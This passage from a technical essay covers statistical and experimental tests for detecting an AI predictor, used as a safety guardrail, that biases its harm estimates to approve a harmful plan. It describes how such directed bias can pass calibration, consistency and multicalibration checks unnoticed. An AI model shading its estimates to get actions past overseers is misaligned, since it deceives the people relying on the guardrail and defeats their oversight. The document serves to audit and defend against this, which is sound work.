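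A directed bias found on an exactly solvable problem is strong evidence, because the reference answer is beyond dispute. Finding none is much weaker evidence that none will appear in deployment. Exactly solvable problems are most useful for measuring a and b, the ordinary patterns of error, and for checking the test itself. A tester can add an artificial bias of known size to the answers and see whether the analysis recovers it.

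### Events that have resolved

Questions about real events have known answers once the events are over, and prediction markets and forecasting sites provide many of these answers. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), for example, draws 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket.

On the log-odds scale, an outcome of 0 or 1 is infinite, so a single forecast has no finite deviation from it. The tester has to compare the average forecast for a group of questions with the share of them that came true. One outcome is about as informative as a reference answer with a standard deviation of 1/√(p(1−p)) in log-odds, where p is the probability of the event. This is 2 at a probability of 50%, 3.7 at 8% and 10 at 1%, so the noise is worst for the rare harms that guardrails are meant to catch.

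Suppose people carry out 100 unrelated actions, each with an 8% chance of harm, and the predictor gave each one 3.9%. Its estimates imply about 4 harmful results, and the true average is 8, but the actual count typically varies by about 2.7 in either direction by chance. A bias of 0.75, enough to let the whole twenty-step plan through, is therefore hard to detect from the count.

Most published work on resolved questions uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system built on language models whose scores on the benchmark ForecastBench were indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But squaring hides the direction of a small bias here too, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* points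 out that a low score alone doesn't show how much a model has worked out about an individual question. If 5% of events happen, someone who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything else about them.

The choice of questions is also narrower than the totals suggest. The forecaster must not already know the answer, so *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used only markets that resolved after the training data of every tested model ended. Its sample of 300 questions had only one to four in some categories. Sorting questions by their effect on a target outcome would similarly leave some groups with few questions. Guardrails leave other answers missing, because when a guardrail blocks an action, no one finds out whether the action would have caused harm.

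Errors measured against outcomes also include errors in the posterior itself, which β is not meant to include. If the posterior is too low for some danger that arises mostly in steps of the plan, an honest predictor's error will vary with s and look like a directed bias. The distinction matters for finding out what went wrong in training, but it may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the guardrail is safe.

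### More computation from the same system

The same system can produce a slower answer to any question, including ones that will never resolve. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, this answer is the average over explanations proposed by the second network, the Explainer. The gap between the fast answer and this average measures what the predictor loses by answering quickly.

But every probability in the slow calculation, including how likely each explanation is to be true, comes from the predictor under test. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as "not an independent source of truth". The comparison therefore measures the bias of the fast answer minus the bias of the slow one. If the fast answer's bias β is 0.75 and the slow answer keeps 80% of it, the tester sees only 0.15.

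They do give a reason to expect the slow answer to be more honest. Training penalises explanations whose probabilities don't fit together, so a false reassurance would need a whole chain of false but consistent estimates. But such a chain can look plausible. Suppose a procedure causes harm only if three things happen in turn, each with a probability of 43% given the ones before, so that the overall probability of harm is 8%. A predictor that puts each at 34% arrives at 3.9%. Each of the three estimates is off by only nine percentage points, and the slow answer matches a fast answer of 3.9%.

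Agreement between the two answers is therefore weak evidence that β is zero. Disagreement that varies with s is more informative, because it means at least one of the answers has a directed bias, although the comparison can't show which. The slow answer is a better reference when it relies less on the predictor's own judgement. When Gemini wrote and ran a simulation in the protein worlds, a person could have read the program and checked its assumptions against the stated rules. Real questions don't come with a list of rules, and the model that writes the program also chooses what to assume.

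### Other models and human forecasters

A second model, even one trained separately, may share many of the first model's errors, so it may be a less independent judge than it seems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

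The figure overstates how much the models' misjudgements have in common, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If the true probability of every question were 50%, and two forecasters misjudged it by independent errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, their errors under Spiro's definition would still have a correlation of 0.96. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models put too much probability on "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

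Tests with fixed correct answers avoid the problem, and models' errors overlap a good deal on these tests too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to agree more in their mistakes. On one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though the paper's authors knew of no public link between the two.

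Errors that the predictor and the reference share are a problem for an accuracy test. In a test for β, they cancel out of d − e, which helps if they are unrelated to s. Suppose the predictor and the other model each have undirected errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.32, compared with 0.5 if the reference were an exact posterior. If both networks had missed the same family of theories in toxicology, the comparison would also remove that source of confusion.

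A reference is unsuitable if it has the same outcome-directed bias as the model being tested. Shared bias is most likely when the two models come from the same developer, learned from each other's output, or were trained with rewards for the same kind of result. Models that share little besides their training text are safer, though that text might itself favor some outcomes.

Human forecasters learn differently from models and can be more accurate. In Spiro's sample, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. But human forecasters are expensive, and no panel can work through thousands of questions about laboratory procedures. They are also not fully independent of models that learned from human writing. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the community's average errors in five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with those of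 the models. On the smaller set that resolved later, the correlation was −0.28. Each figure is based on only five points, so neither is strong evidence. Forecasters may also care about the target outcome, as the cautious experts did in the first example, and this can easily create an error that follows s.

### Pairs of questions with equal answers

Some errors can be detected without a reference answer. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and Sudhir (2024) give the example of a forecaster who assigns a 60% chance to both a Democratic and a Republican win in the same election. Someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against both forecasts. Paleka and Sudhir score forecasters by the size of such profits, and find that this score correlates with the forecasters' Brier scores once the events resolve.

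Filbry and colleagues checked three models for contradictions of this kind in 30 sets of forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most of the sets contained a contradiction for almost every model and type of check. When they asked all the questions in a set together, only 10% of the sets contained one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only a single set did for Gemma 4. A model that has its earlier answers in context can make later answers consistent with them, so separate conversations are a more demanding test.

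The attraction for measuring β is that the unknown reference cancels. Take two questions with the same log-odds L. Subtracting one answer from the other, on the log-odds scale, gives

difference = β·(s₁ − s₂) + noise

The terms a and b·L cancel too, but β also cancels if both questions have the same s. For example, two paraphrases of "Will this step cause harm?" lead the guardrail to the same decision, and a biased predictor can underestimate both by the same amount.

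Asking for the opposite doesn't help either. The probabilities of "this step will cause harm" and "this step will cause no harm" must add up to 1, so their log-odds must add up to zero. With a little algebra, the model of d gives

sum = 2a + noise

The reference changes sign from one question to the other, and so does s, because a high answer to the second question gets the step approved. Both b·L and β·s therefore cancel, and the check detects only a constant shift. More elaborate checks have the same limit, since any answers that come from a single probability distribution will pass them all. For example, a predictor could start from a prior tilted toward theories in which the plan is harmless, compute the posterior perfectly, and give answers that are all consistent with each other.

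Bengio and colleagues recommend tests with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments, mainly to check that the predictor understands what a statement means. To detect β, the tester needs two questions with the same reference answer but a different s, and has to be sure that changing s doesn't change the reference answer. If the change in s reveals anything about the answer, the difference in evidence will appear as bias.

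The table compares the five approaches.

| Reference | Cost | Noise | Questions covered | Bias it can miss or create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Building each artificial world | None, or a little from simulation | Small problems with every rule stated | Misses bias that appears only when answers have consequences |
| Resolved events | Waiting for outcomes and excluding questions whose answers the model already knows | Very high, about 3.7 in log-odds for one question at 8% | Events with a public outcome | Misses small biases on rare harms; can mistake a poor posterior for a biased predictor |
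| Slower answer from the same system | Extra computation | Low, and falls with more samples | Any question | Misses whatever bias the fast and slow answers share |
| Other models or people | Low for models, high for experts | Moderate, and lower where undirected errors are shared | Any question within their competence | Misses shared directed bias; creates false bias if the judges favour or fear the outcome |
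| Pairs with equal answers | Writing pairs and checking that they are equivalent | Only the predictor's own | Any question with a valid partner | Misses all directed bias if s is the same for both; creates false bias if the evidence differs |

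## Statistical tests for bias toward a known or unknown outcome

The usual check on a probability forecaster is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it assigns a 4% probability happen 4% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it assigns. A forecaster with a directed bias can pass this check because errors in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose a predictor answers 4% to 100 questions about harm. (Numbers here and below are invented unless attributed to a named source.) Fifty questions concern steps of the harmful plan, each with a reference probability of 6%, and fifty concern the operators' countermeasures, each with a reference probability of 2%. The expected number of harms is 3 + 1 = 4 in 100, which matches the predictor's 4%, so its calibration is perfect. But its log-odds deviate from the reference by −0.43 on the steps and +0.71 on the countermeasures,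 so all 100 errors favour the plan, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold passes fifty actions it should have blocked. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) warns of the same problem with the histograms that forecasters use to check calibration, where biases under different conditions can cancel out and go unnoticed.

These answers don't prove that the predictor is biased toward the plan. A predictor that couldn't tell steps from countermeasures would give both groups their overall average, which is also 4%. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in decisions about people. An algorithm can give every member of a group the group's average probability of repaying a loan, which is perfectly calibrated but hurts the members who are likely to repay. To distinguish a failure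 to tell the groups apart from bias toward the plan, a tester needs steps and countermeasures that have the same reference.

### Regression on the direction variable

When the tester can name the target outcome in advance, they test for bias by fitting the deviation model, d = a + b·L + β·s + noise, with linear regression. The tester codes s for every question before seeing any of the predictor's answers, preferably with a second person coding the same questions independently. Coding mistakes usually hide a bias rather than create one. If a random 10% of the signs are wrong, the coefficient is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so a true β of 0.75 is estimated as 0.60.

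The tester then computes d for each question and fits a, b and β by least squares. Because L is in the equation, the estimate of β uses only the part of s that the reference probability can't predict. This controls for a predictor that shrinks or exaggerates, provided that the error is linear in log-odds. Questions with s = 0 also help to estimate a and b.

Ordinary standard errors are calculated as if errors were independent across questions, but questions about the same laboratory or the same server share causes of error. With 20 questions from each of 20 scenarios and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, treating all 400 questions as independent gives β a standard error of 0.025. If a fifth of the noise variance is common to a whole scenario, and every question in a scenario has the same s, the correct standard error is about 0.055. An estimated β of 0.08 is then 1.5 standard errors above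 zero instead of 3.2.

*Clustered* standard errors correct for this by adding up the errors within each scenario before estimating how much they vary, but they are unreliable when there are few scenarios. It is better to balance the values of s within each scenario. If each scenario contains ten questions with s = +1 and ten with s = −1, the shared error affects both groups equally and cancels when they are compared, and the standard error falls to about 0.022.

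A permutation test checks the result without assuming a straight line. The tester sorts the questions into groups with nearly equal references, shuffles the values of s within each group, and recomputes β after each shuffle. If the errors are unrelated to s once the reference is fixed, the real assignment is as likely as any shuffled one, so its β should not be unusually large. If 4 of 999 shuffles give a β at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

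Shuffling only among questions with similar references has the clearest advantage over the regression when a straight line describes the error poorly. For example, a network that never outputs a probability below 2% overestimates very rare events but is accurate elsewhere. Shuffling within groups removes most of this error whatever its shape, but each group must be narrow enough that its references are nearly equal, and large enough to shuffle. Six questions with three of each sign allow only 20 arrangements, so a single group of that size can never give a p-value below 0.05, while four such groups together allow 160,000 arrangements.

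Questions that share a scenario and a value of s have to move together in the shuffle, or the test will count shared errors as independent evidence. The tester can also shuffle within subjects to control for a weakness in any one of them, such as toxicology.

### A two-by-two example

The table shows four kinds of question, classified by whether the event is rare or common and by whether a higher answer hurts or helps the plan. The last three columns give the deviations of three noise-free predictors. One shrinks every answer toward 50%, one shifts answers in the plan's favour, and one does both, with a smaller shift in the plan's favour.

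| Question | Reference | s | Shrinks (b = −0.307) | Favours the plan (β = 0.75) | Both (b = −0.307, β = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this step of the plan cause harm? | 8% | −1 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.45 |
| Will this countermeasure cause harm? | 8% | +1 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +1.05 |
| Would this countermeasure stop the plan? | 92% | −1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.05 |
| Is the security team already dealing with this? | 92% | +1 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.45 |

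Shrinkage changes sign between the rare and the common events and does not depend on s, while the directed bias changes sign with s and does not depend on how common the event is. The preference can't be identified from any single number in the last column, and the errors on the plan's own steps are even in the direction opposite to the plan. But taking half the difference between the two rare questions cancels the shrinkage and gives (1.05 − 0.45)/2 = 0.30, and the same calculation for the two common questions also gives 0.30.

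An unbalanced set of questions can hide a bias as easily as it can create the appearance of one. Suppose that 90% of the questions with s = −1 are about rare events and 90% of those with s = +1 are about common events. A predictor that shrinks as in the table and has a β of 0.60 will have an average deviation of zero in both groups. Comparing the two groups separately for rare and common events recovers the 0.60. The regression does too, but the correlation between s and L makes the standard error of β about 1.7 times as large as with a balanced set.

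The tester should still look at the rows separately. A predictor might favour the plan by 0.75 on rare events, where the guardrail makes its decisions, and not at all on common ones. A single coefficient for a balanced set would be 0.375, which understates the bias on rare events and overstates it on common ones.

### What economists infer from biased forecasts

Economists have asked for decades whether professional forecasters make honest mistakes. The standard test, which Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced in 1969, regresses what happened on the forecast:

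outcome = c + k·forecast + noise

An unbiased forecaster has c = 0 and k = 1. The forecasts are too extreme if k is below 1 and not extreme enough if it is above 1, so c and k serve the same purpose as a and b. A second version regresses the forecast error on anything the forecaster already knew, such as last quarter's growth. A nonzero coefficient means that using that information could have improved the forecast. Regressing d on s is a test of this second type, but it uses the posterior instead of the outcome, which is noisier.

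Both tests assume that the forecaster tries to minimise squared error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, point out that the two errors are seldom equally harmful. A shop that orders too little stock loses sales and customers, while one that orders too much pays for storage. They studied 108 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, each with at least 20 quarterly forecasts of output growth. Ninety of them underpredicted growth on average, and the standard test rejected unbiasedness for 29 at the 5% level. When the test allowed for unequal penalties, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, the rate expected by chance alone.

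Their method uses forecast errors to infer the losses that the forecaster attached to them. In its simplest form, the loss is α times the size of the miss when the outcome is above the forecast, and 1 − α times the size when it is below. The forecast that minimizes expected loss is the value that the outcome falls below with probability α, so the share of outcomes below the forecast estimates α. If growth came in below the forecast in 12 of 40 quarters, the estimate of α is 0.3, and the forecaster's loss from overprediction was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the loss from an underprediction of the same size. For most of the real forecasters, the estimated loss was also greater for overprediction, though only a modest asymmetry was needed to explain the bias.

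Elliott and colleagues introduced the method in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), published as *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), and applied it to IMF and OECD forecasts of government budget deficits in the G7 countries. There too, allowing forecasters to weigh over- and underprediction unequally could change whether the forecasts were judged rational, and with that allowance the data seldom contradicted rationality. Chatagny and Siliverstovs (2013) used the same method on tax revenue forecasts from 26 Swiss cantons between 1944 and 2010, and found unequal weights in most of them.

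The calculation finds the loss function that would make the observed errors optimal, so it will return α = 0.3 both for a cautious forecaster and for an incompetent one who missed a source of growth. α therefore can't be read as a measure of what the forecaster wanted. Elliott and colleagues prove that the standard regression can't separate the two cases either, because different mixtures of inefficiency and asymmetric loss give the test the same chance of rejecting. In some mixtures the two effects cancel, and a badly inefficient forecaster looks unbiased. They also caution that their own test has little power with so few forecasts per person. Patton and Timmermann allow the loss function to be unknown, but only by assuming more about how the data are generated.

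The fuller version of the method uses extra information, which helps somewhat. It tests whether the share of outcomes below the forecast is the same after a boom as after a recession, as it should be for a forecaster with a fixed loss function. The corresponding test for a predictor checks whether its asymmetry stays the same when s changes sign.

A network can easily acquire an asymmetry unrelated to any plan. If its developers count every harmful example twice in training, a network that minimises the usual logarithmic loss will double the odds it gives to harm, a deviation of log 2, or +0.69, on every question about harm. This weighting is a preference, as Fornasiere and colleagues would call it, but it shifts the constant a and leaves β at zero.

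Unequal penalties for overestimates and underestimates can also distort β. Elliott and colleagues show that they create a spurious coefficient on any variable correlated with the size of the forecaster's errors. Suppose a predictor lowers its answers in proportion to its uncertainty, by 0.75 on the plan's steps, which are hard to judge, and by 0.25 on the countermeasures, which are easier. The regression will give a β of 0.25, even though the same rule produced every error. Matching the questions on difficulty as well as on reference removes this spurious effect.

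### Betting against the predictor

A regression with a fixed number of questions gives a valid p-value only if the tester checks the result once. Someone monitoring a deployed predictor will want to check every week and stop as soon as the evidence is strong, but repeated checks produce false alarms. Testing by betting avoids this problem. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) explains the method using a fictitious gambler who is sceptical of a system and arranges her bets so that she expects to make money only if her suspicion is right.

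Here the gambler suspects a bias toward a named outcome. She starts with one unit of money. For each question the predictor answers q, she chooses a stake λ, and then the event happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0). Her money changes by the rule

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ·(y − q))

She bets on the event with a positive λ and against it with a negative one. She must choose λ before she learns y, and keep it small enough that a loss can't take her wealth below zero. If q is the correct probability, y − q averages zero, so no choice of stakes gives her an expected profit. The chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter when she stops.

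If the predictor favours the plan, she knows to bet on harm for the plan's steps and against harm for countermeasures. Suppose the reference probability of harm is 8% in both cases. For a step, the predictor gives 3.9%. The stake that maximises long-run growth then risks about 4% of her wealth, and her wealth slightly more than doubles if harm occurs. For a countermeasure, the predictor gives 15.5%, and her bet gains about 9% when no harm occurs and loses about half her wealth when it does. With equal numbers of each, she typically needs about 140 questions to multiply her money by twenty.

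A guardrail would block the countermeasures at 15.5%, so a tester would not see their real outcomes. A tester with reference probabilities can instead use them to draw each outcome at random, and the guarantee still holds if those probabilities are correct.

The same gambler usually goes broke against a predictor that underestimates the harm of both steps and countermeasures, answering 3.9% to each. She makes money on the steps, but she loses more than twice as much, measured in log wealth, on the countermeasures. The 1-in-20 guarantee doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes the answers are right on average. A careful tester would estimate a and b on separate questions, use them to correct the predictor's answers, and have the gambler bet against the corrected answers.

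A variant scores each question 1 if the corrected deviation favours the target outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Without a directed bias, the average score should be 1/2 if the remaining noise is as often positive as negative. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) runs two gamblers on data of this type, one who profits if the mean is above the stated value and one who profits if it is below. The average of their fortunes gives a valid test in both directions, which is useful when the tester doesn't know whether the bias is toward the outcome or away from it.

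*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses similar bets to compare two forecasters of yes-or-no events, without assumptions about how the data arise. A tester could subtract the suspected bias from the predictor's estimates and compare the corrected estimates with the originals. If the corrected estimates are better, the bias was real, or at least the correction removed some error.

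Slow outcomes make betting less efficient. When forecasts look one period ahead, the gambler settles each bet before placing the next, but at longer horizons many bets are open at once. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) therefore treats its evidence as strictly valid at any stopping time only for the one-period forecasts. For forecasts that resolve k periods later, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* raises the evidence threshold from 20 to 20 × 2.718 × log(k), which is 135 when k is 12.

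A gambler can win only if she can see the feature that the errors depend on. In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used model, Chronos-2, on daily sales at 1,115 shops. The model forecast quantiles, which are levels that sales should stay below a stated share of the time. A gambler who knew only how often past sales had fallen below the forecast rarely found anything wrong with forecasts near the middle of the range. Gamblers who also knew whether the shop was running a promotion, or whether it was Saturday, made money far more often.

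Antonov and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. If the errors average out over everything a gambler can observe, her expected log wealth never rises, however she bets. Her test is still valid, in that it rarely flags a good forecaster, but it has no power to detect these errors. On 1,000 simulated series with perfect forecasts, the false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%. A guardrail audit has the same limitation if it records only questions, answers and outcomes, and not what each answer would bring about.

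They also found that a gambler with one well-chosen feature sometimes succeeded sooner than one who had to learn from all of them. When nobody knows which feature matters, the tester can divide the starting money among many gamblers, each using one feature, and add up their fortunes. The same method gives a first test for an unnamed outcome, with one gambler for each candidate outcome. If there are 1,000 candidates and only one is right, that gambler's share has to grow 20,000-fold before the total reaches 20 times the starting money, so the search requires more questions.

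### Testing against a whole family of patterns

Researchers in several fields of theoretical computer science have generalised this idea, mostly out of concern about discrimination. They test the predictor for a family of bias patterns rather than a single suspected one, and require it to pass every test.

*Multiaccuracy* is the closest to the test for β. It requires the residuals (outcomes minus answers) to be uncorrelated with every function g in a chosen family, meaning that the average of g(x)·(y − q) must be within ε of zero for each g. If the family contains only the function s, this is the test for one named outcome, without the adjustment for L. A tester who suspects a thousand outcomes can code a direction variable for each and put them all in the family.

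Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration*, which is stricter than multiaccuracy. It requires the predictor to be calibrated within every group in a family. Suppose half of the plan's steps have a 6% chance of causing harm and the other half have a 20% chance. The predictor gives 4% for the first half, which gets them past the guardrail, and 22% for the second half, which changes nothing because the guardrail would block them anyway. The average residual over all the steps is zero, so the predictor satisfies multiaccuracy for the group "steps". It fails multicalibration because harm follows 6% of the steps for which it predicted 4%.

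Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration only on groups that some computation of limited complexity can pick out from the data beforehand. An auditor who chooses a group after seeing the outcomes, with enough freedom, can always find people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked something about those people, or they may just have been lucky. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%, and both forecasts turn out perfectly accurate. The mayor of the first city can still complain that her sunny days had an 80% forecast of rain, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. Coding s before looking at the errors also keeps chance outcomes from influencing the coding.

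*Decision calibration* requires predictions to be reliable for the decisions people make with them. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines a version that must hold for every decision-maker who chooses among at most a given number of actions, whatever their losses. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to more complicated losses. For a guardrail that either permits or blocks each action, the average predicted harm must match the average real harm among the permitted actions, and separately among the blocked ones.

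*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a related measure, the *calibration decision loss*, as the most that anyone could lose by trusting the predictions, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The measure is very hard to estimate from data because it covers every such decision. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) makes it more tractable by limiting how a decision-maker may correct the predictions.

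Used in a guardrail, these measures can miss outcome-directed bias entirely. In the opening example, the predictor gives 4% for both steps and countermeasures, and harm follows 4% of the time overall. A decision-maker who sees only that number loses nothing by trusting it, so the calibration decision loss is zero and all fifty steps pass the guardrail. The measures protect the user's average payoff, whereas the directed predictor redistributes its errors among actions that look alike to the user. To detect this bias, the auditor has to apply the test separately to questions with different values of s.

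*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) describes a test of whether any program in a given family can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the predictor's probabilities. A predictor passes if every program outputs "real" equally often in both cases, to within ε. According to the paper, if the family contained all efficient programs, even the most sceptical scientist could not refute the predictor by observation alone. A program given s could flag harm on steps of the plan, which would occur 8% of the time in the real outcomes and 3.9% in the simulated ones.

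The difference of about four percentage points applies only to the steps. If steps make up one query in a thousand, the overall gap is about 0.00004, far below any tolerance a practical audit could use. Multicalibration has the same weakness, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guarantee accuracy only on groups that make up at least a stated fraction of the population. An auditor worried about rare, safety-critical queries therefore has to sample them deliberately and treat them as a separate population.

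### The difficulty of searching for a pattern

A large family of groups requires surprisingly little extra data. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm for building a multicalibrated predictor, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 40 yes-or-no facts about each query, an auditor could define about a trillion groups, each by a subset of facts that must all be true. The natural logarithm of a trillion is only about 28. Computing time may grow in proportion to the number of groups, however, because the algorithm may have to check them one by one.

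There is probably no general shortcut for finding a biased group. If each question is labeled with its residual and the predictor's estimates are too low for some group, membership in that group helps predict the labels. Finding a biased group therefore amounts to finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. This problem is called *weak agnostic learning*, where "agnostic" means that no rule in the family has to fit the labels well. Conversely, if a predictor answers 50% on any set of examples with yes-or-no labels, a rule that predicts the labels picks out examples on which the predictor is wrong. A method that always found such errors quickly would therefore also solve the learning problem quickly.

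*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that auditing a given predictor for weighted calibration, where each pattern is a weighting of the questions, is equivalent to agnostic learning. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a similar connection for building a multicalibrated predictor. For some families of groups, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the time needed to build one grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. These are worst-case results, so a bias that follows a simple feature, such as whether a question mentions a certain company, may still be easy to find.

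Recent theory has mostly established how much data is needed, usually to build a predictor that meets the standard rather than to audit an existing one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that if the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, multicalibration with error ε needs about 1/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes a million examples instead of ten thousand. With a fixed number of groups, the requirement stays at about 1/ε². *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) studies an intermediate standard that combines overall calibration with multiaccuracy, and finds that it can require less data than full multicalibration. This is encouraging for tests of β, which need the residuals to be unrelated to s but don't need calibration within every group.

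*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) assumes that the auditor already has a procedure for finding the rule in a family that best fits any given data. For an error of ε, its algorithm needs about 1/ε³ examples and 1/ε⁶ runs of the procedure, multiplied by a measure of the family's complexity. At an error of 0.1, that means thousands of examples and millions of runs. The result is useful where good learning software exists, but the hard part of the problem is finding the best-fitting rule, which the algorithm leaves to the assumed procedure.

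*Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) reports that when there are many possible answers instead of yes or no, checking for perfect calibration can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of answers. On a finite sample, some calibration measures give a better score to a forecaster who misreports the probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) presents a measure that gives the best expected score for reporting the correct probabilities, which matters if anyone trains a predictor to do well on the audit.

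An auditor can use a second network as the search procedure. The auditor gives it the text of each question and a description of how people will use the answer, and trains it on half of the questions to predict the deviations. If it also predicts the deviations on the other half, they follow a real pattern. The auditor still has to identify that pattern, because it may reflect a topic such as toxicology, the length of the questions, or anything else that makes a network inaccurate. Only a pattern that matches the direction variable of some outcome, after the usual controls, is evidence of directed bias.

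If the second network finds nothing, the result applies only to patterns it could have learned from those questions. Suppose an auditor codes s for 1,000 outcomes and the predictor favours one of them by 0.75, but only on the 1% of questions that arise while the usual security staff are away. The coefficient for that outcome averages 0.0075 over all the questions, so the predictor will probably pass. If the family also includes each direction variable multiplied by "staff away", the coefficient on those questions is 0.75. But somebody has to think of including these products, or use a search wide enough to find them.

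## Perturbation tests: changing the stakes, the wording or the weights

Regression, permutation tests and betting can show that a predictor's errors correlate with the direction variable s, but the cause may be something the tester forgot to control for, such as the predictor's weakness in toxicology. An experiment depends less on anticipating other causes. The tester keeps the question and evidence fixed, varies what people will do with the answer, and checks whether the answer changes.

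### Accidents and agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. This definition calls for the same sort of experiment. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

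The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips on ice and goes the opposite way from the one it chose. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese chooses right, but so does a mouse that always chooses right. To tell them apart, the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, lets the mouse learn this, and observes which way it chooses.

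Kenton and colleagues point out that definitions based only on observed behaviour, including the one by Orseau and colleagues, can classify a lucky accident as an agent. A predictor that lets the plan through because it underestimates every rare harm is such an accident. If the guardrail blocked actions with low estimates instead of high ones, this predictor would give the same estimates and the plan would be blocked. A predictor biased towards getting the plan approved would raise its estimates, if it had information about the new rule and could respond to it.

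Many systems can't respond to a change in the effects of their actions. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat most policies learned by reinforcement learning the same way, because these policies are frozen once training stops.

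A trained predictor is also frozen, but its answers depend on the context, so it can react to consequences described there. It might instead have acquired a fixed habit in training, such as giving low estimates for anything one laboratory does, because such estimates once led to something that training rewarded. Changing the description of the consequences will not change that habit, so detecting it would require retraining the predictor with different consequences. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent such habits from forming.

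### Swapping the consequences

In an invented example of a test, a laboratory tried out a cleaning procedure last March, and a sealed file records whether anyone was injured. The predictor reads a description of the procedure and estimates the probability of an injury. It also reads in its context that the people behind the harmful plan use computer account K, that the canteen uses account M, and that the operators will close one of these accounts or leave it open depending on the estimate. A coin toss decided which estimates lead to closure.

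| Account at stake | If the answer is 5% or more | If the answer is below 5% | s | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (the plan) | Close it | Leave it open | −1 | 4% |
| K (the plan) | Leave it open | Close it | +1 | 8% |
| M (the canteen) | Close it | Leave it open | 0 | 6% |
| M (the canteen) | Leave it open | Close it | 0 | 7% |

Both answers about account K leave it open. But the answers also change slightly when only the canteen's account is at stake, perhaps because closing an account after a *low* estimate of harm is an unusual rule and unusual text lowers the predictor's confidence. The tester has to subtract this effect of the wording.

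Let w₊ and w₋ be the effects of the two arrangements on the log-odds, apart from anything to do with the plan. In the pair for account K, a and b·L cancel as before, and so does any weakness in the subject of the question. Half the difference between the two answers, in log-odds, is

β + (w₊ − w₋)/2 + noise

The pair for account M gives (w₊ − w₋)/2 + noise. In the table, the first quantity is 0.37 and the second is 0.08, so the estimate of β from this question is their difference, 0.29. A real test would average the estimates from many questions.

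The swap controls for some effects of wording even before any subtraction. The two prompts about account K contain the same words in a different order, so a predictor whose estimates become more cautious whenever a prompt mentions closing an account will be equally cautious in both. Comparing a prompt that mentions consequences with one that omits them would not control for this effect. The tester should still write each arrangement in several ways, with each branch first in some versions, and run each version more than once if the predictor's answers vary between runs.

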